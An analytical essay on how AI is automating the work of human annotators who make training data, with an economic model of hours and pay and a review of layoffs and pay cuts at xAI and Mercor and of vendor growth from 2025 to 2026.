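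For some tasks, the gap between AI and human work is already small. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to act safely, compared rubrics on 200 examples. Scores from GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from those of a human-revised rubric by 0.115 on average. Scores from GPT-5.1's five attempts differed from one another by about as much, 0.120. The human-revised rubric was generally stricter. People had revised criteria to make it rather than writing them from scratch, which might explain some of the similarity.

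### Making tasks and environments

Annotators also invent the tasks that models practice on, and self-play could replace this work. Computers became very strong at Go by playing against themselves, with the rules determining who won. Similarly, one copy of a language model can set problems for another to solve, and the problems can get harder as the solver improves. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a system called Absolute Zero, which its creators describe as "self-play reasoning with zero data".

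In self-play, where a model trains on problems it generates, something outside the model has to check the answers. A computer can check code by running it. But if a model writes a legal problem and also grades the answer, nothing corrects its errors about the law.

Models can build whole environments too. *AutoEnv* (2025) used an automated system to generate environments from 100 themes for about $4.12 each. Models wrote 75 of the themes without help, and 60% of these led to an environment that passed every check. People reviewed and revised the other 25, and 80% of those passed. The review helped mainly by reducing inconsistent rules, which came from theme descriptions that were too abstract or redundant. With so few themes, the difference could partly be luck. At this price, the roughly one thousand environments that the lab employee generated with internal tools would have cost only around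 $4,000.

Passing such checks shows that an environment works, but not that training in it is as useful as training in one that people built. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for self-improving AI systems, concludes that individual environments alone can't provide practice that is varied and reliable enough on a large scale.

Realistic workplaces are especially hard to invent. According to Huxiu, vendors buy the internal records of bankrupt companies, and one vendor, Humanlaya, looks for companies that had about 100 employees at their peak. Vendors use the emails, chats and business records to rebuild the company as a simulation. The records show what employees did but seldom why, so vendors also have to hire people who know the work.

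### Why easily checked work goes first

A model doesn't have to be right every time to replace a person. If checking is cheap, a lab can generate many examples and throw the bad ones away:

cost per usable example = (cost of making one + cost of checking one) ÷ share that pass

Cheap checking matters more than a high success rate, as two invented examples illustrate. Suppose a model writes solutions to a math problem for one cent each, a program checks them for almost nothing, and one in ten is right. Each correct solution costs about ten cents and takes no human time. Suppose another model drafts legal memos for $1 each, a lawyer spends half an hour checking each one at $120 an hour, and half of them pass. Each good memo costs $122 and takes an hour of the lawyer's time. If the lawyer would have needed four hours to write one, the lab saves $358 per good memo, but it still needs the lawyer.

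Simple labeling is also easy to automate, because a lab can check a small sample and trust the model to label the rest. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes early findings that models did well at tasks such as deciding whether a text was positive or negative, but that people were still better at sarcasm, ambiguity and subtle context. Generalist annotators are the most exposed to automation because they do much of the simple labeling.

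The work left for people is mostly deciding what a good answer looks like. A lab can use one rubric to grade thousands of answers, so it has good reason to pay experts to work on it. As models improve, fewer people can spot their mistakes. Huxiu reports that some tasks now have 40 or 50 criteria, and a few have more than a hundred.

Vendors are preparing for this shift. Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that designs reinforcement learning environments, in July 2026, and maintains that human experts remain irreplaceable in fields such as law, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor also estimates that labs have only 2–5% of the data they need, Huxiu reports, but Mercor's business depends on labs believing this.

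Demand for experts could also fall. Huxiu reports that a lab can buy 100,000 examples and rework them into perhaps 300,000 without buying more. Experts also spend less time on each rubric when they correct a model's draft. If the time fell from ten hours to two, labs would have to order five times as many rubrics to keep the same number of experts busy.

### When human data comes from a chatbot

Labs that pay for human work sometimes receive AI output instead. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdsourcing sites. Of those 100, 44 had seen workers use language models. Others may have missed it, since there is no reliable way to detect AI text and the most experienced researchers reported it more often. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers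 use AI to write text. Nine respondents to the survey itself said they had used AI for some of their answers.

The labs' own contractors also use AI to complete their tasks. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three people who worked on OpenAI projects, and two said colleagues had lost their jobs over it. Contractors who review other people's work look for repetitive wording, too many dashes and suspiciously fast completion. An internal document forbids them to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, or to say why they suspect someone, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

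AI use is even harder to detect in ratings than in writing, because a multiple-choice answer contains no prose to examine. Futurism reports that Mercor has caught contractors using AI to rate the output of AI models. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting this by comparing workers' answers with each other and with a chatbot's. If two workers agree only where the chatbot gives the same answer, they probably add little that the lab couldn't have got from the chatbot.

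Vendors may be doing something similar on a larger scale. Huxiu mentions rumors that they sell synthetic data with an expert's endorsement, but these are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

Hidden AI use can make the data worse. AI-written text tends to be less varied than human text, and Velutharambath and colleagues warn that training on it may contribute to model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from other models' output. Careful filtering seems to matter more than whether a person or a model produced an example. When Skywork added 12 million unfiltered preference pairs to its training data, its reward model did no better than it had with the small original set. Skywork got steady improvements from millions of pairs that models had filtered using human-labeled examples. A lab can filter data it knows is synthetic, but it may trust a chatbot's answer too much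 if it thinks an expert wrote it.

Human work isn't always reliable either. One contractor told Cox of choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

Secret AI use doesn't show up in labor data, because vendors still hire and pay the people who submit the chatbots' answers.

### Cheaper annotation or a self-improving pipeline?

A pipeline is self-improving only if models both generate and grade its training material with little human input. Most of these replacements for human annotators just make annotation cheaper. When a model applies an expert's rubric, each hour of the expert's time covers more grading, but the lab still needs a new rubric for each new kind of task. Programs that check answers to human-written problems also depend on people, who have to write harder problems once a model can solve the existing ones.

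Self-play in code and mathematics comes closest to a self-improving pipeline, because models can write new problems and a program can check the answers. Generated environments also qualify if they score the model automatically and people don't have to review each one. Model-written rubrics would qualify if labs used them without the expert review that Tkachenko and colleagues recommend.

A pipeline can also run without people but barely improve. Xu and colleagues tried their method without human labels, so the reward model learned only from GPT-4o's labels and its own corrections. After five rounds, its accuracy on the conversation data had risen from 75.0% to 75.7%. With human corrections, it reached 87.7%. Constitutional AI could have the same problem. A model can apply a set of principles to any number of answers, but more labels won't help if it misunderstands a principle.

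Even a pipeline that improved itself would leave researchers with a lot of work. Huxiu describes a team that drew its model's abilities as a tree, with more than 20 basic skills and 80 or 90 areas of use. Researchers work through the tree, adding data, changing the mix and running experiments to see which abilities improve. Insiders told Huxiu that 90% of DeepSeek's researchers do work related to data. If so, data is a much larger part of AI research than Owen's interviews suggested in 2024. But a lab could automate the production of data and still need researchers to decide what data its model needs.

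The automation of annotation and the automation of AI research are most closely connected in coding. Programs can check much of the code, so coding is one of the first areas where a pipeline could become self-improving, and it is also a large part of AI researchers' work. The clearest early sign that AI research is being automated would therefore be fewer jobs for the programmers who write and check code used as training data, even if the total number of annotators hardly changed.

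## What should happen to hiring and pay if pipelines need fewer people?

Hiring can rise even when each piece of training data takes less human work, because labs may buy more data once it gets cheaper. Total annotator hours are the product of two quantities:

H = Q × h

The hours labs pay for (H) equal the number of units of data they buy (Q) times the human hours per unit (h). Suppose experts who used to spend ten hours writing a rubric now correct a model's draft in four, so h falls by 60%. If labs respond by ordering three times as many rubrics, H becomes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times what it was. Annotators would work 20% more hours even though AI had taken over most of the work on each rubric.

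### How much does AI assistance reduce h?

Experiments outside the labs differ widely on how much time AI saves annotators. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labeled ambiguous videos with and without labels prefilled by an AI. The prefilled labels cut the average time per video from 190 seconds to 146, or 23%. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a project to mark the grammar of medieval Latin documents by correcting a program's output over nine rounds. Time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50, or 81%, though practice may explain some of this. The largest drop comes from *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), in which two experts labeled 25 interviews about pupils' needs. They took 2.8 minutes per case with an AI draft, against a baseline of 30 minutes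 without one.

To keep total hours the same, labs would have to buy 1.3 times as much data after the smallest of these drops, and more than ten times as much after the largest.

Pipelines usually still need some human time. In the Latin project, the share of words that people had to correct leveled off near 14–18% after about five rounds, because some passages allow more than one analysis. *Taurus* (2026) relabeled CT scans for about a dollar per case in model costs, but experts still had to adjudicate the labels before anyone could train on them.

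Without that kind of expert review, h can get close to zero. For *RubiCap* (2026), models wrote rubrics for grading descriptions of 50,000 images. This cost about $628, or 1.3 cents an image, compared with $5–10 for human annotation.

### When does cheaper data mean more hours?

How much Q rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that human time is the whole cost of data, that hourly pay w stays the same, and that e is the same at every price. A unit then costs w × h, and labs buy an amount proportional to (w × h)^(−e). Multiplying this by h gives total hours:

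H is proportional to h^(1 − e)

So when h falls, hours fall only if e is below 1. If h drops by 60% and e is 0.5, labs buy 58% more data and hours fall by 37%. If e is 1, purchases grow just enough to keep hours constant. The tripled order for rubrics corresponds to an e of about 1.2. If e is 2, hours rise to 2.5 times their old level.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary jobs. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas imagines a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten a day and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm fires nine workers. If a lower price attracts enough new buyers, the firm hires more workers instead.

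Nobody appears to have measured e for training data. It may be high, because labs have yet to teach their models many skills. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and mentions narrow job listings, such as one for people who turn old documents into polished Word files. If thousands of such skills are still too expensive to teach, cheaper data would make many of them worth teaching.

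But a lab doesn't have to keep paying to teach a skill that its models have learned. Mercor (2025) contrasts filing taxes, a cost that recurs millions of times, with teaching a model to file them, a fixed cost. The company used this contrast to argue that human work becomes more valuable, but a fixed cost also means that a lab's thousandth tax example is probably worth much less than its first. So e may be high now and drop as labs run out of useful things to teach.

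### Compute costs and growing budgets

Besides human time, labs pay for vendors' overheads and for the compute to generate, grade and train on each example. If these other costs come to c per unit, the full price is w × h + c, and human time makes up a share s of it. A 1% fall in h then lowers the price by only s × 1%, so hours rise only if e × s is greater than one.

By 茄子's figures, s is about two-thirds at Mercor, so hours would rise only if e exceeded 1.5. Counting the lab's own compute would raise that threshold.

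In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated how much compute labs would soon use on a single reinforcement learning task. They assumed a model makes 64 attempts at the task in each training run, each attempt 500,000 tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). They valued the compute at $15 per million tokens, the price customers then paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. That comes to $480 per run, or $2,400 if the lab uses the task in five runs. A lab's own costs are lower than what it charges customers, but it gives up that revenue when it uses the chips for training.

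Suppose the task also takes ten hours of human work at $120 an hour, or $1,200. Human time is a third of the full price, so e would have to exceed 3 for hours to rise. If e is 1.2, a 60% drop in h would lower the price by only 20%, and hours would fall by about 48% instead of rising by 20%.

Higher expert pay makes s larger. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour to attorneys in October. At that rate, ten hours would cost $4,000, and hours would rise if e were above 1.6. If e were the same for both kinds of data, AI assistance would be more likely to reduce the hours of low-paid annotators than of highly paid ones.

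Compute also limits how long hours can keep rising. As h falls, human time becomes a smaller part of the price, so each further drop in h lowers the price of data only slightly. Even if e is high, hours peak when s falls to 1/e and then decline toward zero. Cheaper compute would delay the peak.

The size of s is hard to estimate for a real lab because it depends on which compute is counted. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that data labeling in 2024 cost 3.1 times as much as the compute for the final training runs of leading models. This excludes compute for earlier experiments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that includes compute for serving customers. By comparison, Epoch AI cites a September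 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the following year.

Growing budgets raise hours whatever e is. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. In the earlier simple case, where human time is the whole cost, h falls by 60% and e is 0.5, hours fall by 37%. If labs also wanted four times as much data at any given price, hours would instead rise to about two and a half times their old level.

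Data budgets may grow more slowly than that, though still quickly. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue puts spending with data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year and predicts more than $100 billion by 2030, which would mean roughly doubling every year. Erdil and colleagues also expect labs to spend more on each task, since training an expensive model on poor tasks wastes compute. That could raise h, because labs would put more human work into each task even as AI made the work faster. However, the company that published their argument builds such tasks, and it may be easier for labs to buy more chips than to find more good experts.

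### Generalists and experts

A single figure for h hides differences between generalists and experts. Suppose that for each unit of data, an expert paid $100 an hour spends four hours writing a task and its rubric, and generalists paid $20 an hour spend a total of 20 hours grading answers with the rubric. Each group costs $400. If a model then does 90% of the grading at negligible cost, the price of a unit falls from $800 to $440.

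If e is 1, labs spend as much as before and buy 82% more units. Experts work 82% more hours, generalists work 82% fewer, and total hours fall by 55%.

In this example, generalists and experts are complements. Labs need both for every unit, so automating the generalists' work creates more work for experts. They would be substitutes if a lab could improve its model equally well with one expert's rubric or with fifty generalists' comparisons. If AI then made comparisons cheaper, the lab would buy fewer rubrics, and experts would lose hours even though nobody had automated their work.

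Most cases lie between these extremes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a buyer switches between two inputs. When generalist work gets cheaper, experts gain hours if σ is smaller than e and lose them if it is larger. In the grading example, σ is zero. Edwin Chen has said that the new kinds of training data are almost complementary to the old ones, which suggests that σ is fairly low in practice, although he runs a company that sells both.

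### Why the remaining human tasks can gain value

So far hourly pay has stayed fixed. To see how automation could change it, economists divide jobs into tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) distinguishes a displacement effect, when machines take over tasks people used to do, from a reinstatement effect, when new tasks appear that people do relatively better. Annotation has had both effects, as models took over some of the comparing of answers and labs began to order rubrics in bulk. But new tasks don't always arrive fast enough to make up for displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth over three decades partly to faster displacement and weaker reinstatement.

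*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops the assumption, made in many task models, that automating one task has no effect on how well a person does the others. Its model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together instead of adding them, because one bad component can ruin the whole product, as the failure of an O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

For example, say an expert has eight hours to build a training task in four steps: inventing a problem, writing the rubric, grading sample answers and testing the result. Quality is proportional to time, and two hours on a step gives a quality of 1. If AI does some of the steps, also at a quality of 1, the expert can divide all eight hours among the rest:

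| Steps done by AI | Expert's hours per remaining step | Quality of the finished task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33 = 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | none | 1 |

Gans and Goldfarb call this mechanism "focus". It can work even if the AI is worse than the expert. If AI does one step, the finished task improves as long as the AI's quality on that step is above 0.42. Actual gains would be smaller, because spending four times as long on a rubric wouldn't make it four times as good. But the expert's time can still become more valuable as AI does more of the other steps, and pay can rise with it.

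When AI takes over the last step, quality in the example falls back to 1. The lab might accept that, because it no longer has to pay the expert and can run the AI as often as it likes. aleximas adds that a company gains most from automating the last human task in a job, because it can't save the whole wage until then. An annotator who only compares answers has fewer tasks to automate than someone who builds whole environments.

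Hiring and pay could change suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb find that companies may automate several tasks at once, even if the technology improves smoothly. *Workflows and Automation* similarly finds that if doing one task makes a worker better at related tasks, automating the first few tasks in a group has little effect on output, while automating the rest has a larger effect.

People may lose even a step they still do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that letting AI run a whole chain of neighboring steps can cost less than giving one of them to a person, and that AI is more likely to do a step when it does the steps next to it. An expert who approves rubrics that one model writes and another applies would be in this position, because AI does the steps before and after the approval.

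Pay also depends on which tasks AI takes. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two groups of US clerks whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost mostly simpler tasks such as basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their inflation-adjusted pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept tasks such as counting and stocking. Their numbers rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

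Autor and Thompson attribute this to how many people can do the remaining work. Fewer people qualify for a job when only the hard tasks are left, and more qualify when only the easy ones are. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because employers needed only so much accounting.

### Predictions for three stages of automation

With automated grading, models apply the rubrics, and people write tasks and check a sample of the grades. Generalists lose work, and experts gain it if automated grading complements what they do. Vendors have to offer experts more because they are scarce, but generalists are easy to replace, so their pay stays close to what they could earn elsewhere. The average advertised rate rises even if nobody gets a raise, because the lowest-paid postings disappear. Grading projects shrink, but projects to build tasks may get longer. Erdil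 and colleagues expect labs to rely on full-time experts who spend months on this work.

In automated task writing, models draft the problems and rubrics, and experts correct them. The experts' own h falls, but their total hours could rise or fall depending on e, compute costs and budgets. Reviewing a batch of drafts takes less time than writing it, so projects get shorter unless labs order much bigger batches. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that changes in pay follow changes in a job's most expert task. If reviewers have to catch errors that only a specialist would notice, vendors will keep asking for specialists and paying them well. If the model supplies the medical knowledge and people only check that the criteria are clear, vendors can hire someone without a medical degree for less.

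In a pipeline that needs almost no people, models write the tasks, grade the answers and decide which examples to keep. Extra spending then creates little work for people, so job postings fall in nearly every field even if budgets keep growing. A few specialists may still audit the results.

The effect on pay at that point is less clear. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the whole economy and finds that wages collapse if AI can do every task, but may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks left for people. In one scenario summarized in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. But annotators can take other jobs. As long as law firms pay well, lawyers will leave annotation rather than accept very low rates, so a collapse in demand would reduce their annotation hours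 more than their hourly pay.

| What to observe | Automated grading | Automated task writing | Almost no people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postings | Fewer for generalists, more for experts | Few for generalists; experts could go either way | Fewer for both, in nearly every field |
| Hourly pay | Up for experts, flat or down for generalists | Up if people keep the hardest step, otherwise down | High for a few auditors; flat or down for others |
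| Project length | Shorter for grading, longer for building tasks | Usually shorter | Brief, occasional checks |
| Credentials demanded | Higher | Higher if people keep the hardest step, otherwise lower | Very high for the few who remain |
| Experts per generalist | Up | Could go either way | Unreliable, because both numbers are small |

These predictions assume labs automate in this order. A lab could automate all three stages of its coding data while people still graded legal answers, so the predictions work better for a single field than for the whole market.

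### The ratio of experts to generalists

The least ambiguous sign in the table is a rising ratio of expert to generalist hours, which indicates automated grading. If both groups work on every unit, Q cancels out:

expert hours ÷ generalist hours = (Q × expert hours per unit) ÷ (Q × generalist hours per unit)

The ratio does not change when a lab doubles its purchases, because both totals double, and it does not depend on e. In the grading example, it rises from 0.2 to 2 whether or not labs respond to the lower price by buying more data. The ratio is less reliable if the two groups are close substitutes. When σ is above one, labs respond to cheaper generalist work by buying so much more of it that the ratio falls.

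The ratio is less useful once models write the tasks, because labs then need fewer hours from experts as well. It would be stronger evidence of a pipeline that needs almost no people if experts' hours and pay both fell in many fields at once while labs spent more on training. If experts were just harder to find, their hours would fall but their pay would rise.

Total headcount is a poor measure because it mixes changes in h with changes in Q and counts generalists and experts together. It could rise by 20% while AI took over most of the work on each rubric, or fall by half while labs spent the same amount and wanted far more experts. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without knowing how much data the labs ordered, which the labs keep secret.

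## What have hiring, pay and layoffs done since 2025?

Since 2025, several large employers have cut generalist annotators' jobs or pay, while vendors known for supplying experts have grown severalfold. This pattern looks most like the first of the three stages of automation, in which models take over grading. But neither xAI nor Mercor gave automation as the reason for its cuts, and Mercor offered the people it had cut nearly the same work for less money.

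The period began with growth. In January 2025 the vendor Turing, which contracts software developers and scientists, had just tripled its revenue, according to The Star's *AI data startup Turing triples revenue to $300 million* (2025). Its chief executive, Jonathan Siddharth, expected labs to depend more on companies like his as they ran out of new internet text to train on. xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, added about 700 people to its annotation team between February and September.

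### The layoffs of late summer 2025

GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 of its Google raters without warning. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja) summarizes WIRED's reporting on the layoffs and the concern that the raters had helped train their replacement.

That concern is reasonable, because people whose ratings train a reward model are helping to build a substitute for some future rating work. But labs had trained reward models for years while vendors kept hiring raters. The layoffs alone don't show that a model replaced these 200 people. Showing that would require evidence that Google still wanted as many ratings as before and that a model now supplied them.

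These jobs are also hard to classify as generalist or expert. In 2023 Google began building a team of "super raters", which included writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees. If some of the 200 came from that team, they were highly educated people doing grading work. Their layoffs would fit the prediction for automated grading, but anyone who sorted layoffs by credentials would count them as lost expert jobs.

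The cut at xAI was larger and easier to classify. xAI employs its annotators directly and calls them AI tutors. On Friday, September 12, it dismissed at least 500 of the 1,500 people on this team, its largest. Pavithran, in *Elon Musk's xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*, quotes the email xAI sent them. After reviewing its human data work, the company had decided to expand its specialist tutors faster and scale back "general AI tutor roles", and it no longer needed most of the generalists.

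xAI had told the team on Thursday night to take tests in subjects such as coding, finance and medicine, with a deadline the next morning. A little over 200 people finished them, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Those whom xAI dismissed lost access to its systems at once, but it went on paying them until their contracts ended or until November 30. Payroll data could therefore have missed the cut for up to eleven weeks.

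When reporters asked about the layoffs, xAI pointed them to a post promising to "immediately" make its specialist team ten times larger. At the time, it had 13 listings for tutors, at $45 to $100 an hour, though one listing can be for many hires.

This is the closest match since 2025 to the prediction for automated grading, in which generalists lose work and experts gain it. If everyone xAI dismissed was a generalist and nobody else left, the specialists' share of the team immediately rose by half, whatever it was before. But the email describes a change of priorities. xAI might have decided that more ratings of everyday conversation would no longer improve its chatbot, Grok, very much. In that case, xAI stopped wanting the generalists' work done rather than handing it to a model. The cut also reversed most of the hiring since February, so xAI may just have hired too many generalists.

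### Less money for the same work

Two months later, on November 11, 2025, Mercor told contractors that it was ending a large project for Meta, codenamed Musen, according to Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. More than 5,000 people had worked on Musen at its peak. Mercor cited "project scope changes" and soon offered contractors places on a similar project called Nova, which paid $16 an hour, down from $21 on Musen.

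Both were generalist projects. Musen's contractors compared the outputs of different models and, Forbes reported, worked with short videos from Meta's apps to teach AI to recognize people and products. In Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, one contractor who moved to Nova said the tasks were the same. Another said Mercor had replaced an earlier project with a similar one that paid $10 an hour less. A Mercor spokesperson called the information inaccurate, declined to say which details were wrong, and said the company tells contractors from the start that the work is temporary.

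The simplest explanation for the 24% pay cut is that Mercor could find enough people at $16. Several contractors disliked the offer, and one said they had wanted to boycott Nova but couldn't afford to. The cut also fits the prediction that generalists' pay will stay flat or fall as models take over grading. But if a model had taken over Musen's work, Mercor would have had no reason to recruit people for Nova, let alone promise them steadier work and a higher weekly limit on hours.

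Automation could still have contributed indirectly. xAI had just dismissed 500 generalists and Scale AI had cut a generalist team in October, so more people were looking for this kind of work. If models had replaced any of those workers, the added competition for jobs would have pushed down pay at Mercor even if none of Mercor's own work was automated.

The hourly rate fell by about a quarter, from $21 on Musen to $16 on Nova, but weekly pay could have risen or fallen, depending on a contractor's hours. A contractor who worked 40 hours a week on Musen earned $840 and would need 52.5 hours on Nova to earn as much. Mercor told contractors that it had chosen the lower rate to give them more stable earnings. In Musen's last weeks, it had sometimes paused the project and cut promised hours. Someone getting only 25 hours a week on Musen earned $525, and would have earned $640 from 40 hours on Nova.

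The end of Musen may also have distorted Mercor's average pay. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, put the average at $95 an hour in September. If that was the average for 30,000 contractors working equal hours, 5,000 of them on Musen, the other 25,000 averaged about $110. When Musen ended, the overall average would have jumped to about $110 without anyone getting a raise. If all 5,000 had then joined Nova, it would have dropped back to about $94.

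### xAI's specialists in 2026

xAI did go on to recruit specialists. In March 2026 it was advertising for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to teach Grok about subjects such as distressed debt, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). Then it stopped. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported on June 3 that the company had paused hiring across a range of professions, and called this a potential shift in how it develops its technology.

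Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that xAI paused hiring because so many people had applied that its human resources department couldn't process them all, according to *Elon Musk's xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok 'AI Tutors'* (Bhowmik, 2026). The sources didn't expect the pause to be permanent. The company was also reorganizing after its merger with SpaceX. It had laid off more staff in early March, including some outside the training team, and two training managers had left, one in charge of finance and the other in charge of medicine, law and science.

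The tenfold expansion probably never happened. A week after the pause became public, xAI put an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink service in charge of the team. According to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026), the note announcing the appointment described a team with hundreds of experts. For hundreds to be a tenfold increase, xAI must have had fewer than 100 specialists in September 2025, when about 1,000 people remained on the team after the layoffs. That is possible if most of those who stayed were generalists, but xAI had said it no longer needed most of its generalists.

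The pause doesn't show whether xAI needed less expert work. The company might have stopped hiring experts because models had begun writing Grok's training tasks, or because it had more applicants than it could interview. It could also have moved the work to a vendor, since it hires annotators itself while its rivals mostly use vendors. Its own job postings would then have disappeared while people went on training Grok. The large number of applicants does count against one part of the prediction for automated grading, that experts become scarce and employers have to offer them more.

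### Growth at the vendors

While these employers were cutting, data vendors were taking in large sums. The figures below are not directly comparable because some are revenue over a period and others are annualized, meaning that a company scaled up its revenue from a recent month or quarter to a full year.

| Vendor | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About $360 million in all of 2025 | $614 million in the first half of 2026 |
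| Handshake AI | $5–10 million annualized, in 2025 | Nearly $1 billion annualized, a year later |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion annualized, in 2024 | $1.4 billion in 2025 |
| Turing | $300 million, reported in January 2025 | – |

Weinberg and Hornstein reported that Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025. That means average monthly revenue rose from about $30 million to $102 million, or 3.4 times as much. The table's figure for 2025 comes from the same report. 茄子 describes the 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier, which would be much slower. By June, Mercor's revenue had reached an annual pace of $2 billion, and the company told investors to expect $2.8 billion by December.

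Handshake, which began as a job site for students, grew even faster from almost nothing. Its annualized revenue from AI training was $550 million in January 2026 and nearly $1 billion when Weinberg and Hornstein reported it later that year. Surge seems to have grown slowly by comparison. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates its annualized revenue in 2024, and Moreau's (2026) *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* gives a 2025 revenue figure that is only 17% higher. The true growth was probably faster, because a growing company's annualized revenue is higher than what it earned over the year. The only figure for Turing is too old to show what has happened since.

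The annotation market as a whole grew less than its fastest-growing vendors did. Mercor and others took on customers who had left Scale AI, so part of these vendors' growth was existing work changing supplier.

Broader counts also show growth. Deel, a payroll company, found that demand for AI training roles rose 283% worldwide in 2025, according to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*. Deel counted more than 70,000 people training AI at over 600 organizations, most of which can't be frontier labs because only a few exist. In October 2026, data annotator ranked fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing US jobs, PYMNTS reported.

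Investors expect the growth to continue. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. Foody argued in the announcement that demand for specialized knowledge compounds as models become more capable. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to sell to Chinese model developers. In an August job advertisement, Handshake predicted that spending on training data would grow to three to five times its current level within a few years. Both companies profit if people believe these predictions, but their revenue shows that labs were still increasing their orders in mid-2026.

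Labs that make foundation models will probably account for less of Mercor's future growth. Mercor expects to earn more from startups and large ordinary companies than from these labs by 2028, and expects the labs' share of its revenue to fall from 91% in early 2026 to below a third by 2030.

### Did people work more hours?

Revenue can grow without anyone working more, because vendors can raise their prices or keep a larger share. Mercor now keeps a larger share. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子. If contractors' pay made up nearly all of those direct costs, that pay rose to about 3.1 times its 2025 level while revenue rose to 3.4 times.

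That gap is small so far, but Mercor expects it to widen. It told investors that its margin would reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Its margin would rise from 33% to 46% if revenue grew by nearly a quarter while contractor pay stayed the same. An estimate of human work based on revenue would then show growth that hadn't happened.

Mercor has also published what it pays contractors. In October 2025 it said it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day. In May 2026, *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026) put the total at over $2 million a day, for more than 30,000 people active each week. Two-thirds of the company's June revenue pace would be about $3.7 million a day, close to the $4 million that The Star reported in 2026.

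These figures make it very likely that people worked more hours. Daily pay rose to about two and a half times its October level. If hours had stayed the same, average hourly pay would have had to rise from $95 to more than $230, far more than most experts could get. Mercor kept giving 30,000 as its number of contractors, though the definition changed from people it managed to people active each week, and the company may have kept the figure because it is a round number. Either way, a count of Mercor's contractors would have shown no growth while their total hours probably about doubled.

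Handshake pays about $60 million a month to more than 30,000 people, or roughly $2,000 each on average (Handshake, 2026). Its median advertised rate for math and science work open to US residents was $75 an hour in late 2026. At that rate, $2,000 is about 27 hours' pay, or about a sixth of the $12,000 a full-time worker would earn in a month.

Advertised hourly rates can overstate what data workers earn, because projects can end abruptly. According to Huxiu, the former content marketer Katya first came across Mercor through a LinkedIn advertisement from another company, Crossing Hurdles, which offered copywriting work at $45 an hour and up. When she later took a job with Mercor, the project stopped after two days. If she had worked eight hours each day at $45 an hour, then waited until the end of the second week for more work, she would have earned $720, or $9 an hour over two 40-hour weeks.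 Unpaid training, which AWU-CWA and TechEquity list among US data workers' complaints, lowers real hourly pay further.

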